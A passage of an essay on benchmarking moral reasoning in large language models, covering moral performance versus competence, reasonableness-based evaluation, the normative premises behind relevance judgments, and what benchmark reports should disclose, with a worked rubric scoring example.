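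The method replaces an answer key with the raters' opinions of what is relevant. The researchers' opinions matter too, because they used each model's first response but chose the human response to each story from several candidates, partly by how persuasive its justifications were. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and raters did not consistently prefer their responses to the public's. The ratings cannot show whether the philosophers were no better at the tasks or the raters could not recognise what they did better.

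One of the new stories shows how relevance can depend on a moral view. Julian's grandmother serves him octopus at her birthday dinner, a week after he finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. A reader who thinks animals matter morally will put the book near the top of the list, while one who doesn't may regard it as background. If most raters don't think animals matter morally, a model could lose points for identifying what the other raters consider the whole problem.

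### Appropriate, relevant and reasonable

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that says "no" to everything will forbid the footbridge push, which many people consider the appropriate answer. Rewording the question would expose that the model has not responded to anything about Frank's situation.

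Competence matters because a system that gets the right answer for a bad reason is likely to fail in cases where that reason leads to a wrong answer. Competence is hard to establish, since a model can imitate moral reasoning found in its training data. Haas and colleagues think good evidence of it is still lacking. Results can also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reports that under better conditions even some smaller models do well on four abilities involved in moral reasoning.

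Snoswell and colleagues want evaluators to assess whether a model's answers are reasonable and consistent, instead of comparing them with a ground truth. Reasonable answers to the footbridge case might include both "Frank may push" and "Frank may not push", but exclude "Frank may push because the man is fat". They also want evaluators to examine how well a model reasons and whether users can steer it towards different ethical frameworks.

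The words "appropriate", "relevant" and "reasonable" each have a descriptive and a normative sense. In the descriptive sense, a consideration is relevant if it influences people's verdicts, and a view is reasonable if enough informed people hold it. A survey can establish both, but the result will not always be what these researchers want. Personal force would count as relevant, although Greene thinks it should not, and slavery would have counted as reasonable in societies where most educated people accepted it.

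In the normative sense, a consideration is relevant if it ought to influence the verdict, and a view is reasonable if a person can hold it without a serious moral or intellectual failing. The proposals depend on this sense, which requires a standard. A reasonableness test is less strict than an answer key because it can accept more than one verdict per question, but someone still has to decide which verdicts to accept.

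The change is still an improvement. An evaluator who fails a model for answering that Frank may push has to take a side in a long dispute, whereas failing it for the claim that a man's weight makes him worth less requires only a premise that almost everyone shares. But the test can't determine which answers within the boundaries are correct. If one model answers that Frank may push and another answers that he may not, both can pass, although on most theories at least one of them is mistaken.

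The boundaries can also be too wide, so that a model passes while giving harmful advice, or too narrow, so that a model fails for holding an unpopular view that is correct, as an early opponent of slavery would have failed. It is sensible to draw them by consensus among today's experts, provided that the evaluator presents the result as those experts' judgment and leaves it open to challenge.

### What an evaluation should report

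The title of a benchmark rarely tells readers what standard its scores depend on. An evaluation should therefore report:

- **What the score means.** It might measure fit with a population's opinions, correct use of a named theory, stability under certain changes, or the quality of reasons as certain experts see it. If the researchers also claim that a higher score means better moral judgment, they should say why.
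- **The normative premises, as sentences that someone could deny.** "We removed irrelevant content" is too vague. "A foul smell earlier in the day does not change what a person ought to do" is specific enough to dispute.
- **Who set the standard, and where they disagreed.** If reviewers delete a criterion as controversial, readers should be able to see it, because the deletion may favour one side.
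- **The individual items and answers.** Without them, nobody could notice that the Himalayan rubric never asks what Alex wants.
- **How the results change under another defensible standard.** A ranking that holds under several standards gives readers less reason to worry about which one the researchers chose.

The last of these is often easy to provide. Under the Himalayan rubric, the sample answer and the version that recommends pushing on both score 55%. If a critic added the criterion "Recommends turning back", with a weight of +3, the sample answer would score 31 out of 54 (57%) and the other version 28 out of 54 (52%). Readers could see that the whole difference comes from the premise that the team ought to turn back, and could decide whether to accept it.
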